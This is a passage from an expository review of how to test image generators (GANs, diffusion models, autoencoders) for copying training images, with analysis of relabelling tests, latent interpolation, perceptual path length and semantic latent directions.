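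Majhi and Bagchi also tested 29 generators trained on CIFAR-10, with training sets of 50 to 50,000 images. They drew 500 samples from each and counted copies using the same distance limit as before, a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. For four diffusion models, at least a fifth of the samples were copies. Another 24 generators produced almost no copies. Eleven of these were diffusion models with at most six copies each, and the other 13 were GANs and variational autoencoders with none. They set aside the remaining diffusion model, which produced 24 copies, as borderline.

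The near-duplicate count in the table below is the number of samples that nearly duplicate a training image minus the number that nearly duplicate a held-out image. All the tests use a 5% threshold.

| Statistic | How chance is estimated | Flagged among 4 that copy | Flagged among 24 that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_U | Bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Relabelling | 4 | 7 |
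| Z_U | Relabelling | 4 | 5 |
| Near-duplicate count | Relabelling | 4 | 0 |

The bell curve was a poor reference for Z_U. The average score over random relabellings should have been about 0, but it ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models trained on 200 images to +14.8 for one of the GANs. The diffusion samples were closer to every real image than real images were to each other, and the GAN samples were farther away.

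For the seven generators flagged by the nearest-neighbour fraction, the relabelling test had already corrected for this effect, so their samples did tend to be closer to training images than to held-out ones. The clearest case is a GAN trained on only 50 images. Of its 500 samples, 83.6% were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none was a copy. A face generator trained on 50 photographs could behave the same way if it combined their backgrounds, colours and poses into new pictures. This would be a form of overfitting, because the generator would depend heavily on its training set even though it reproduced none of the photographs.

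The choice of statistic therefore determines what a positive result means. The near-duplicate count can detect reproduced images, but it would miss the imaginary generator that joins halves of different stored faces. The nearest-neighbour fraction would probably detect that generator, because every output would share half its pixels with a training photograph.

Restricting the test to near-duplicates also makes it more sensitive to copying. Majhi and Bagchi took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy training images. With 10 copies, the near-duplicate count detected the copying in all five repetitions. The nearest-neighbour fraction and Z_U needed 50 copies to detect it reliably.

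The count still depends on a cut-off. When Majhi and Bagchi lowered the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.15 of the typical spacing, the test missed a model that copied a fifth of its samples. At 0.5, it flagged two models that copied essentially nothing. They recommend a related statistic that combines the results from every cut-off up to the chosen one and estimates how many distinct images the model has copied. For a model that reproduced 128 of its 200 training images, the estimate was 116. This statistic flagged one of the 24 non-copying generators, about as many as expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

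### Testing one photograph at a time

The relabelling test assesses a whole model, but the owner of a photograph may want to know whether a generator reproduces that photograph. Majhi and Bagchi studied this in Stable Diffusion, using 61 images that earlier researchers had identified as memorized. For each image, they generated pictures from prompts known to make the model reproduce it and took the median similarity between those pictures and the original.

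A test that uses random images for comparison produces many false alarms. A picture generated from the caption "a man in a red hat" will resemble the photograph that the caption describes more than it resembles a random photograph, even if the model has not memorized that photograph. When Majhi and Bagchi used random images as the reference, the test wrongly identified 596 of 2,365 control images as memorized.

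They therefore measured how closely pictures generated from 300 other captions resembled those captions' source images, none of which the model was thought to have memorized. Using these similarities as a reference, and a procedure designed to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%, they identified 36 of the 61 images. When they used the highest similarity for each image instead of the median, they identified about 46. The median detects images that the model usually reproduces, while the maximum also detects those it reproduces only occasionally.

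### How to read an average similarity of 0.850

These distinctions matter for Deng and colleagues' one-step generator. Its samples had an average similarity of 0.850 to the nearest training image, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs. Deng and colleagues mark lower values as better in their results table.

A generator's average score should be close to the held-out photographs' 0.890, rather than as low as possible. A perfect generator would produce new images from the same distribution as those photographs, so its samples would also average about 0.890. A generator can score lower because its images have defects, lack details that real photographs contain, or show unusual subjects too often. A generator of pure static might well score lower than every model in the table. In the terms of the ranking test, a score below the reference is a possible sign of underfitting.

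Matching the reference would not rule out rare copies either. If 1% of a generator's output were exact copies and the rest matched real photographs perfectly on this measure, its average would still be 0.891.

The same table includes SiT, which generates images in many steps. Its average similarity was 0.845 without guidance and 0.870 with moderate guidance, which pushes samples towards clearer examples of the requested class. The increase could come from more typical images, more copying or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the average alone. A better check would take equal numbers of training and held-out images, count the samples that nearly duplicate an image in each set, and apply the relabelling test to the difference.

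### Do GANs copy their training images?

The direct evidence suggests that ordinary GANs rarely make close copies. Webster and colleagues found no memorization in pure GANs trained on 26,000 faces. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies among 500 samples from each of seven GANs, even though one had trained on only 50 images and another on 100. Finding no copies in 500 samples is still consistent with a copy rate of up to about 0.6% in each GAN, at 95% confidence. The seven GANs were also small and produced 32 by 32 pixel images, and the researchers compared raw pixels, so they might have missed slightly shifted copies.

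Majhi and Bagchi argue that this results from the GAN objective itself, though there is some disagreement. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from training images, and a model that did this perfectly on a finite training set would reproduce those images. A GAN only has to match a distribution, and Majhi and Bagchi see nothing in its objective that forces it to match individual pixels.

Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (2018), argue that the objective does favour memorization if the discriminator is powerful enough. Such a discriminator could distinguish the training images from anything but almost exact copies, so the generator could succeed only by reproducing them. They think the obstacle to memorization is the limited number of seeds used in training. A generator can learn to output training images from all of those seeds and still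 produce something different from a new seed. In a toy experiment with seven data points, they had to train on about 50,000 seeds before new seeds also produced only those seven points.

Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, tested how much the randomness of training matters. They fixed one seed for each of 12,800 training images and increased the batch size to 3,200, instead of drawing new seeds and small random batches at every step. Batches of 3,200 gave much the same results as using the whole set at once. They did this with three datasets, including face photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

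With these large batches, the generated faces were almost indistinguishable from training photographs. The average pixel difference from the nearest photograph was 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and even the worst 5% of samples averaged 11.8. With batches of 50, the average difference rose to 32.8. Adding noise to the fixed seeds during training raised the average difference to 35.6, even with large batches.

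Yazici and colleagues also looked for the generated face nearest to each training photograph. The average difference between the two was 6.6 with large batches and 32.6 with small ones. The GAN that copied most closely therefore left out the fewest training images, which is further evidence that copying and omission are separate faults.

The experiment shows that neither the GAN objective nor the generator's indirect access to the training images, through the discriminator, prevents memorization. But Yazici and colleagues examined images generated from the same fixed seeds they had used in training. Nagarajan and colleagues' results suggest that new seeds could give quite different images, so the experiment does not show how often such a GAN would copy in ordinary use. The best-supported conclusion is that GANs can memorize, but that the randomness of normal training makes close copies uncommon.

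### Why tests for copying cannot find missing kinds of image

If a face generator matched the target distribution perfectly except that it never produced anyone with glasses, it would pass the tests for copying. Two of the other checks could reveal the omission. Meehan and colleagues separately compare how many images fall in each cell, and Yazici and colleagues search for the generated face nearest to each training photograph.

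In the ranking test, its faces would be about as far from the training set as real faces without glasses are. Meehan and colleagues include only cells with enough generated images in C_T, so a cell made up entirely of people with glasses would simply drop out of the score. In latent recovery, photographs of people with glasses would have large errors, but this would be equally true of training and held-out photographs, and the gap between the two sets would stay close to zero. (The errors themselves can help to locate omissions, but the gap discards that information.)

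The relabelling test would not detect the omission either, because people with glasses are about equally common in the training and held-out sets. Even a generator that produced the same invented face every time would pass the near-duplicate count, as long as that face was not close to a real photograph. These tests detect differences between how the generated images relate to the training photographs and how they relate to the held-out ones, and omitting a kind of face affects both comparisons about equally.

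## What does a smooth transition between two seeds show?

Latent interpolation does without the training photographs altogether and examines only how the generator's output changes on the way from one seed to another. For the CelebA generator, the usual procedure is:

1. Draw two seeds, z₁ and z₂, that each produce a realistic face.
2. Compute evenly spaced seeds, often about ten, on the straight line between them: z(t) = (1 − t)·z₁ + t·z₂, with t running from 0 to 1.
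3. Generate a face from each seed and print the faces in a row.
4. Look along the row for abrupt changes and unrealistic faces.

The reasoning behind the test comes mainly from Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), whose *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced the DCGAN. They "walked" through the latent space instead of running a nearest-neighbour search, because Theis and colleagues had shown how easily small shifts make such a search fail. They wrote that sharp transitions can be signs of memorization, while meaningful changes, such as objects appearing or disappearing, suggest that the model has learned relevant representations. Using a generator trained on about 3 million photographs of bedrooms, they moved between nine random seeds, and every image on the way looked plausibly like a bedroom. In one row, a room without a window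 slowly gained a giant one.

A generator that had stored photographs would have to divide the latent space among them. Along a path through that space, the output would remain one photograph until the path crossed a border, then switch to the next. Very small training sets do produce this pattern. In *Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained GANs on 10 images and saw a "stairlike" latent space, in which the output barely changes for a while and then jumps.

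Jumps are therefore a reasonable warning sign. Many researchers also treat smoothness as evidence that a model has not memorized its training data. *Few-shot Image Generation via Information Transfer from the Built Geodesic Surface* (2024) states that smooth interpolation "disproves overfitting". *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) takes it as a sign of little overfitting in GANs trained on only 100 images. Ayyubi (2019), in *GANspection*, concludes from interpolation and from vector arithmetic on seeds that GANs learn a distribution rather than memorize. *GMem* (2024), which presents an image generator with a bank of stored feature vectors, interpolates between those vectors to argue that the model is not merely a memory machine.

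The best argument for this inference is that if the intermediate images are realistic and unlike any training photograph, the generator is not reproducing a finite list of images, and every pair of seeds yields a continuum of new faces.

### What continuity guarantees

A smooth transition is partly a result of how generator networks are built. They consist of continuous operations, so a small enough change to the seed makes only a small change to the image. Any such network that can produce two different images can also produce infinitely many between them, even if it has memorized its training set.

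Suppose a generator has memorized two photographs, A and B, and its seed is a single number between 0 and 1. Below 0.499 it outputs A, above 0.501 it outputs B, and in between it fades from one to the other. It can produce infinitely many pictures, but 99.8% of its samples are A or B. Ten evenly spaced frames would show A five times and then B five times, so the transition would look like a jump.

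If image A faded into image B over the whole interval, the transition would be perfectly smooth, but the middle frames would look like double exposures. They would also count as new, since the halfway blend is equally far from A and B. The useful test is whether the same intermediate image is both realistic and new.

The DCGAN bedrooms look realistic, but nine seeds are a small sample. Arora and Zhang counted 43 images with the same corrupting noise pattern among 900 samples from a DCGAN they trained on bedrooms. At that rate, nine random seeds would produce no images with this pattern about 64% of the time.

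What a smooth transition shows also depends on the subject of the images. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) reports that interpolations often fail to give coherent pictures when the two images differ greatly in spatial structure. Researchers usually train on a version of CelebA in which the faces are centred and aligned, so any two already have much the same layout, and a smooth transition between them is less impressive than one between two bedrooms.

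### A perfect generator that fails the test

The result of interpolation also depends on how a generator arranges its images in the latent space. This arrangement can change without affecting how often the generator produces each image, as a short derivation proves.

Suppose the target distribution is uniform on a circle. The seed u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the generator outputs the point at an angle of 360u degrees. This generator matches the target distribution exactly. Interpolating from u = 0.2 to u = 0.3 moves the output smoothly from 72 to 108 degrees.

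Now insert a step that replaces u with v = 1000u mod 1, which means multiplying u by 1,000 and keeping only the part after the decimal point. For any a between 0 and 1, v is at most a exactly when u lies between k/1000 and (k + a)/1000 for some whole number k from 0 to 999. Each of these 1,000 intervals has length a/1000, so

Pr(v ≤ a) = 1000 · (a/1000) = a.

So v is also uniform, and the new generator produces exactly the same distribution as the old one. But the path from 0.2 to 0.3 now takes the output round the circle 100 times. The output still changes continuously, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same point. A row of frames would not show this movement. Eleven evenly spaced frames would be ten laps apart and would all show the same point, and slightly different endpoints could make the frames appear to make large random jumps.

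Both generators match the data distribution perfectly, but only one has smooth transitions. A rough path therefore does not prove that the distribution is wrong, because the test concerns the latent coordinates and not the distribution.

Trained networks are unlikely to be this scrambled, but the same separation appears in practice. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, trained several GANs on handwritten digits and scored each one by how well a separate network could distinguish its output from held-out digits. Two of the GANs had almost the same score, although one's images changed smoothly between seeds while the other's stayed nearly constant and then jumped suddenly. However, they had made the smooth GAN by adding a penalty on uneven speed of change to a third, jumpy GAN, and this also improved the score, which is some evidence that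 smoothness and score are related.

### Why a straight line leaves the training region

A straight line is a poor path between seeds with many dimensions because of their geometry. If a seed consists of 512 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, its squared length averages 512, so its length is usually close to √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost all seeds lie in a thin shell at this distance from the origin.

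The midpoint of two such seeds is much shorter. Each of its coordinates averages two independent numbers, which halves the variance, so its squared length averages 256 and its length is about 16. This is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length, so the generator practically never received a seed this short in training. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the same argument for 100 dimensions, where the length drops from about 10 to 7.

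White's solution is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

slerp(z₁, z₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ]·z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ]·z₂,

where θ is the angle between the two seeds. Two random seeds with 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint is about 0.707·z₁ + 0.707·z₂, and its length is back to 22.6. White compared the two paths on a DCGAN with the same endpoints. The straight lines gave weak images in the middle, and the arcs did not.

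An ugly middle frame may therefore be caused by the path, and a good-looking one can also mislead. According to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the face generator StyleGAN, drawing latent vectors from a shrunken range tends to improve average image quality but loses some variation. In either case, the generator would almost never produce the middle frame from a random seed, so the frame is weak evidence about the generated distribution.

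Slerp preserves the distribution of the seeds exactly only in the limit of many dimensions, as *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) proposes a method whose intermediate vectors follow that distribution exactly. For two independent bell-curve seeds, dividing the straight-line vector by √(t² + (1 − t)²) is enough. White also cautions that a latent space may contain "dead zones" which the generator never learned to use, so a seed of the right length can still give a poor image.

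### Perceptual path length

Judging a row of faces by eye is subjective, and the StyleGAN researchers replaced it with a number called perceptual path length. To compute it, they draw two seeds and a random position t on the path between them. They generate one image at t and another at t + ε, where ε is 0.0001, and measure how different the two would look to a person. The distance d comes from the features of a pretrained vision network, weighted to agree with human judgments of similarity. The score is the average of

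d(G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε))) / ε²

over 100,000 samples, and lower is better. The division is by ε² because d behaves like a squared distance. Despite its name, the score is therefore an average squared speed rather than a length.

To detect memorization, Thanh-Tung and Tran recommend measuring a transition's maximum speed rather than its total length, because images that stay the same, change abruptly and then stay the same again can cover the same length as images that change steadily. This objection applies less to average squared speed. If all the change happens in a tenth of the path, the average squared speed is ten times that of a steady transition of the same length. However, no agreed value separates a memorizing generator from others, and a high score may only mean that the generator's images are very varied.

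The StyleGAN paper uses interpolation for a different purpose, to test whether the latent space keeps visible factors such as pose and hair separate. Features absent from both endpoints sometimes appear in the middle of a path, which suggests that these factors are not well separated. The paper's experiments also provide a real counterpart to the scrambled circle. Some of its generators pass the seed through a "mapping network" of up to eight layers and make the image from the resulting intermediate vector. A path can therefore run through either the seed space or the space of intermediate vectors. The table shows results for a traditional generator with and without a mapping network, trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the distributions of generated and real images through their features, and lower is better.

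| Mapping network | Space in which the path runs | FID | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seeds | 5.25 | 412.0 |
| Eight layers | Seeds | 4.87 | 896.2 |
| Eight layers | Intermediate vectors | 4.87 | 324.5 |

The last two rows describe the same generator, with the same distribution of images, but the path lengths differ by a factor of almost three. Adding the mapping network improved the FID and more than doubled the path length between seeds. Someone who compared the two generators by interpolating between seeds would therefore have preferred the one with the worse FID.

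A year later, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) reported that path length is a useful guide to image quality. In a generator of cat pictures, images tended to look coherent in regions of latent space where the output changed slowly and broken where it changed rapidly. The researchers suggest that because the discriminator penalizes broken images, the generator's easiest response is to stretch the regions that give good images, which squeezes the bad ones into small regions where the output changes rapidly.

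They also warn against simply minimizing the score, because that would produce a generator with "zero recall", meaning no coverage of the real data. A generator that always outputs the same face has a path length of zero, the best possible score. *OOGAN* (2019) describes the same failure, as do Thanh-Tung and Tran.

The researchers trained with a gentler penalty that favours a steady, non-zero rate of change. For photographs of cars, the penalty reduced path length from 981.6 to 651.2, but recall also fell, from 0.493 to 0.452. For faces, path length fell from 158.0 to 122.5 and recall from 0.427 to 0.418. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. Other changes to the car generator improved both scores, so greater smoothness can evidently go with either better or worse coverage.

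### Density between two training images

*Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (Feiszli, 2017) measured how much probability the generator places along the interpolation path. A model that has memorized its training images should place nearly all of its probability on them and very little between them.

The calculation uses the amount by which the generator stretches the latent space. Near a given seed z, a small step in some directions changes the image a great deal and in others hardly at all. The stretching factors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, known as singular values, express these rates of change. Where the generator stretches a region of seeds over many images, each image gets less probability:

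density at G(z) = p(z) / (σ₁ · σ₂ · …),

with the product running over the factors that are not effectively zero. Feiszli then plots the density against distance travelled in image space. Distance in the latent space would be misleading, because a memorizing generator devotes large regions of seeds to almost constant output.

Feiszli trained two variational autoencoders with the same architecture, one on 100 handwritten digits and one on 60,000. In the example shown, the path in the first model stayed constant and then cross-faded in the middle, while the second model changed one digit smoothly into the other. To summarize the density, Feiszli joined each training image to its nearest neighbour and computed

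dip = log p(start) + log p(end) − 2·log p(midpoint).

The average dip was 1.07 for the memorizing model and −0.242 for the other. With natural logarithms, this means that the density at the midpoint is about 1.7 times lower than at the ends for the memorizing model and about 1.1 times higher for the other. The signs differ as expected, but 1.7 is a modest factor for a model trained on 100 digits.

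Scrambling the coordinates affects this measure less. On the circle, the generator stretches the latent space equally everywhere before and after the scrambling, so the dip is zero in both cases. But a path that happens to pass near a third training image can show a falsely high density in the middle, which is why Feiszli recommends joining nearest neighbours. The method also needs a latent vector for each training image. An autoencoder supplies one directly, but for a GAN someone would have to search for it. The only evidence comes from one pair of models trained on simple digits.

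### Smooth transitions from memorized photographs

A morphing program can turn one portrait into another by moving the eyes, mouth and outline of the first towards those of the second while fading between them. The frames in between can be realistic and new, even though the program has stored only two photographs. How close do trained generators come to morphing between stored images?

Generative latent optimization (GLO) has no discriminator and is trained only to reconstruct its training images accurately. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, which adjusts each image's latent vector together with the generator instead of keeping it fixed. On CelebA, the model still interpolated smoothly. Faces slowly rotated from one pose to another, whereas a pixel-by-pixel blend of the same photographs superimposed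 them. Bojanowski and colleagues suggest that many of the attractive properties of GANs come from the convolutional network rather than from adversarial training.

The experiment by Bojanowski and colleagues shows that smooth, meaningful transitions can come from a model whose training never required it to match a distribution. It does not quite show that a memorizing model can pass the test, because they used about 200,000 faces, and Webster and colleagues found that GLO models memorize small training sets but almost stop doing so at 8,192 faces.

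GLO also shows how transitions can look better than ordinary samples. *Generative Latent Implicit Conditional Optimization when Learning from Small Sample* (2020) describes the relatively low quality of images from newly drawn latent vectors as probably GLO's main weakness, and reports poor images even from vectors close to the learned ones. But Bojanowski and colleagues drew new vectors from a bell curve fitted to the learned ones and considered their samples quite good.

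GANs trained on a handful of images behave more like the morphing program. Kong and colleagues removed the stair-like jumps by adding a penalty that makes the generator's output change in proportion to the mixture of seeds. With 10 training images, their generator combined hairstyles, beards and glasses into faces that were not in the training set, and they argue that smoothing the latent space is in effect the same as fighting memorization. But *Smoothness Similarity Regularization for Few-Shot GAN Adaptation* (2023) finds that this method and a path-length penalty both "resort to gradually interpolating between the provided training samples", with results that look unrealistic or lack diversity. That paper proposes a rival method, so its comparison may be biased. *Image Generation From Small Datasets via Batch Statistics Adaptation* (2019) reports fairly consistent but blurry transitions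 from a generator trained on 25 images, while a variant of the method blended images almost pixel by pixel.

These generators no longer memorize in the narrow sense of copying whole photographs, but everything they produce for the new subject derives from 10 or 25 pictures. Also, once a generator has been trained with a penalty that makes it smooth, its smoothness is no longer independent evidence that it has learned anything else.

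### Interpolation in diffusion models

Researchers still use the test in its original sense. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) reports no sudden jumps in the predicted depth maps when interpolating between two scenes, and takes this to suggest that its latent space is meaningful. Perceptual path length is also still in use. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) used it to show that adding a learned code to a diffusion model makes transitions much smoother than interpolating noise alone. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) computes it at regular steps along the path instead of at random ones.

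In a text-to-image model, the transition between two seeds also depends on the prompt. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) interpolates between two noise samples with slerp, generates images along the same path under different prompts, and measures how irregular each resulting image path is. A single smooth row from such a model therefore shows the transition for only one prompt and one pair of seeds.

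Much recent work designs methods specifically to produce smooth transitions. *Versatile Transition Generation with Image-to-Video Diffusion* interpolates between the noise vectors of two given frames. Interpolation alone is not enough when the frames show conceptually different objects, so the method also trains a small add-on network for each frame and blends the add-ons and the captions across the transition. The smoothness of the final video is therefore evidence about the whole procedure, and only partly about the original model.

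Other methods search for a better path. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) adjusts the intermediate points so that the model's score function changes as little as possible from one point to the next. The score function estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (2025) compares curves computed among noise vectors with curves computed among the images themselves. These are sensible ways to make a good transition, but they are easier tests to pass than the DCGAN walk, because a successful search shows only that some smooth path exists between the two images.

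### What a path never visits

Every frame of an interpolation is an image the generator can already make. If the face generator cannot produce people with glasses, no path between its seeds will show any. A viewer cannot notice the omission from the row, since neither endpoint has glasses and nothing in between looks wrong.

In the circle example, a generator that outputs the point at 180u degrees covers only half of the target distribution. All its outputs lie on the circle, its transitions are perfectly smooth, and its output moves at half the speed of the perfect generator's. Its average squared speed is therefore a quarter as large, so it gets a better path-length score despite missing half of the distribution.

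Starting the interpolation from a real photograph of someone with glasses requires a seed that reproduces it. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025) notes that GAN-based interpolation works only for pairs of images that fit the GAN's training distribution. Even a training photograph may have no seed that reproduces it. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) found that the surface of images these generators can produce does not pass through the training examples, and passes closer to some images outside the training distribution than to images within it.

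## What does a meaningful direction in the latent space show?

A latent direction is supposed to work on any seed, unlike an interpolation path, which joins one pair of seeds. If n is a direction for smiling, adding a multiple of n to the seed z of any face should make that face smile and change nothing else. The edited image is G(z + αn), where α sets the strength of the change.

Radford and colleagues found such directions by doing arithmetic on seeds. They took seeds that produced smiling women, subtracted seeds that produced women with neutral expressions, and added seeds that produced men with neutral expressions. Their DCGAN generated a smiling man from the resulting seed. Doing the same arithmetic on the images' pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces. They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and could reliably rotate random faces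 by moving their seeds along it.

The arithmetic was unstable with one seed per concept, so they averaged three seeds for each. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a seed consists of 100 numbers from the standard bell curve, and a single direction decides whether a face smiles, with half of all faces on each side. The average smiling seed is then 1.6 units from the average neutral seed along that direction. But any two seeds also differ by chance in the other 99 directions, by a combined distance of about √198, or 14. Averaging three seeds on each side reduces this chance difference to about 8, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.14. A vector made from three examples may therefore still contain many differences unrelated to smiling.

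### Three ways to find a direction

Later methods use far more samples. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, use a linear classifier. They applied it to a progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random seeds.
2. Score each face for an attribute such as glasses, using a separate network trained on CelebA's labels.
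3. Keep the seeds of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
4. Train a linear classifier on 70% of these seeds to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
5. Use the direction at right angles to this boundary as n.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, need no labels. They use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on:

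1. Draw a million seeds and run them through the early part of the generator, such as StyleGAN's mapping network or BigGAN's first layer.
2. Find the principal components of the resulting vectors.
3. For BigGAN, use linear regression to convert each component into a direction for seeds.
4. Move along each component, look at the images, and name any change that is recognisable.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, train a set of directions together with a second network that has to tell them apart:

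1. Choose the number of directions, for example 200 for a progressive GAN of faces.
2. Draw a seed, a direction and a step size at random, and generate the images before and after the step.
3. Let the second network guess the direction and the step size from the two images.
4. Adjust the network and the directions to make the guesses more accurate, and repeat.
5. Inspect the finished directions by eye.

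Directions with similar effects are hard to tell apart, so training favours directions that each change something different.

### The case that directions are evidence of learning

In *GANspection*, Ayyubi repeated the arithmetic with glasses and blond hair on a DCGAN, and with smiles and curly brown hair on a progressive GAN. The DCGAN's faces were so poor that Ayyubi could hardly tell whether the glasses had appeared, but the progressive GAN's results were clear.

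These results give some support to Ayyubi's conclusion that GANs learn a distribution rather than memorize. If a generator were a table of stored photographs in random order, adding the same vector to different seeds would replace each face with an unrelated one. Shen and colleagues tested their classifiers on the 30% of high- and low-scoring seeds they had kept out of training. Accuracy was between 95.6% and 100% for all five attributes they studied (pose, smile, age, gender and glasses), a regularity that a randomly ordered table would not have.

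A meaningful direction shows that the generator's representation is organised, but not that its images have the right distribution. For example, an animation program with 50 stored heads could have sliders for smile, pose and glasses that work on every head, but it could still show only 50 people. A generator can also match the distribution perfectly without having a meaningful straight direction, because straight directions, like smooth transitions, depend on how the generator arranges its latent coordinates.

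### How many random directions look meaningful?

Judging directions by eye leaves a lot of room for selection. According to *SCALEX* (2025), which studies directions in diffusion models, unsupervised methods still rely on people to decide what each direction means. Voynov and Babenko measured how often people find meaning in directions that nobody has searched for. Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision looked at how each direction changed ten random images. They accepted a direction if it consistently changed a single, easily understood factor. The table gives the average share of directions they accepted.

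| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| One number of the seed at a time | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Found by the search | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

The search was much better than chance for digits and anime faces, but almost no better for celebrity faces. An assessor who tried 20 random directions in the celebrity-face generator would accept about six as meaningful, which is enough to fill a convincing figure. On ImageNet, the search was only slightly better than changing one number of the seed at a time.

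The face generator may have many understandable directions because it learned well. But it is hard to say how strongly these directions support that explanation without knowing how a bad generator would score. Neither Voynov and Babenko nor Shen, Härkönen and their colleagues looked for directions in a generator known to have memorized its training set.

Classifier accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Shen and colleagues report 80.1% accuracy for glasses across the 480,000 seeds that were not among the highest or lowest scorers, but they also say that faces with glasses are "really rare" in this generator's output. If fewer than 19.9% of the faces had glasses, a rule that always answered "no glasses" would be more accurate than their classifier. Their 95.6% accuracy on a set with roughly equal numbers of faces with and without glasses is more informative, because the same rule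 would score about 50% on that set.

### Attributes that change together

A direction often changes more than the attribute it is named after. When Shen and colleagues added glasses to a face, its age and apparent gender tended to change too. They explain this with a linear model in which each attribute's score is proportional to n·z, the position of the seed z along a direction n of length 1. If seeds are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the correlation between two attributes equals n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between their directions. For glasses and gender, the cosine was 0.52 and the measured correlation among the generated faces was 0.47, so the model fits fairly well.

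To change glasses without changing gender, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the glasses direction n₁ that it shares with the gender direction n₂, and move along n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂. This is useful for editing, but cleanly separated directions don't show that the generator has learned the correct distribution. Shen and colleagues think the overlap partly reflects CelebA-HQ, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. If the correlation in the real photographs is also 0.47, a generator with perpendicular directions for glasses and gender would, under the same linear model, make the two attributes independent and get their combined frequencies wrong. Deciding whether an overlap is a fault therefore requires measuring the same correlation in real faces.

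Härkönen and colleagues found similar links in other generators. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and making it more of a family car put it in woods or city streets. They suggest this reflects the backgrounds in car advertising. Their direction for wrinkles aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face. Such links may come from the training photographs, but a generator could also exaggerate a weak link or add one that the photographs don't contain.

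The examples used to compute a direction can also link attributes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) computes directions for text-to-image models from pairs of prompts. When the pairs for age contrasted young women with old men, the direction changed gender too. *CASL* (2026) reports another source of side effects in diffusion models. Changing one learned latent dimension kept an edit specific, but changing several at once also changed unrelated attributes.

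### How far can a direction be pushed?

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured the limits of latent directions for simple changes such as zoom, position and brightness. They trained a direction w so that G(z + αw) would match an edited copy of G(z), such as an enlarged version. They used one direction per change for all of BigGAN's ImageNet classes, and measured the main object's size and position with an object detector.

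Moving along the shift directions changed the most common position of the object's centre from 0.3 to 0.7 of the image's width or height. Vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels produced unrealistic images and sharply raised FID. Image quality also fell when the zoom went beyond a factor of eight in either direction. Sometimes the image stopped changing, as when a Persian cat grew no larger after a certain point.

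Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the variety of the training photographs sets these limits. For 100 classes, they generated 200 images at each end of a direction and compared the averages. They correlated this difference with the standard deviation of the same property in the class's training photographs. They repeated the experiment with curved paths, where the direction of each step depends on the current seed.

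| Property | Correlation, straight direction | Correlation, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Moving along a latent direction tends to change a class more when its training images vary more. ImageNet has laptops at many sizes, and BigGAN could vary their size widely, while robins had a narrow range in both. In another example, red sports cars turned blue but fire engines stayed red. All the trends were statistically significant, but squaring the correlations for straight directions shows that training variety accounts for only 8% to 35% of the differences between classes, so other factors also matter.

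Jahanian and colleagues tested for a causal link more directly by training a DCGAN on digits that they had also shifted, zoomed and rotated. Its images kept their shape better under large changes than images from a DCGAN trained on the original digits. The researchers could not get any version of the method to work on CIFAR-10, so this evidence is limited to very simple pictures.

A narrow range is therefore not necessarily a fault. If nearly all photographs of robins show the bird at the same size, a correct generator should rarely show it at any other. A wide range can mislead too, because a direction can lead to seeds that random sampling would almost never produce. Shen and colleagues set the limit for their faces at 5 units from the boundary, beyond which the person was no longer recognisable. Fewer than one random seed in a million lies that far along any given direction. Härkönen and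 colleagues could move only about 2 standard deviations along the first ten or so components before the faces became unrealistic, but up to 20 along a later one that controlled face roundness. Jahanian and colleagues even produced green faces with StyleGAN, though its training set contained none.

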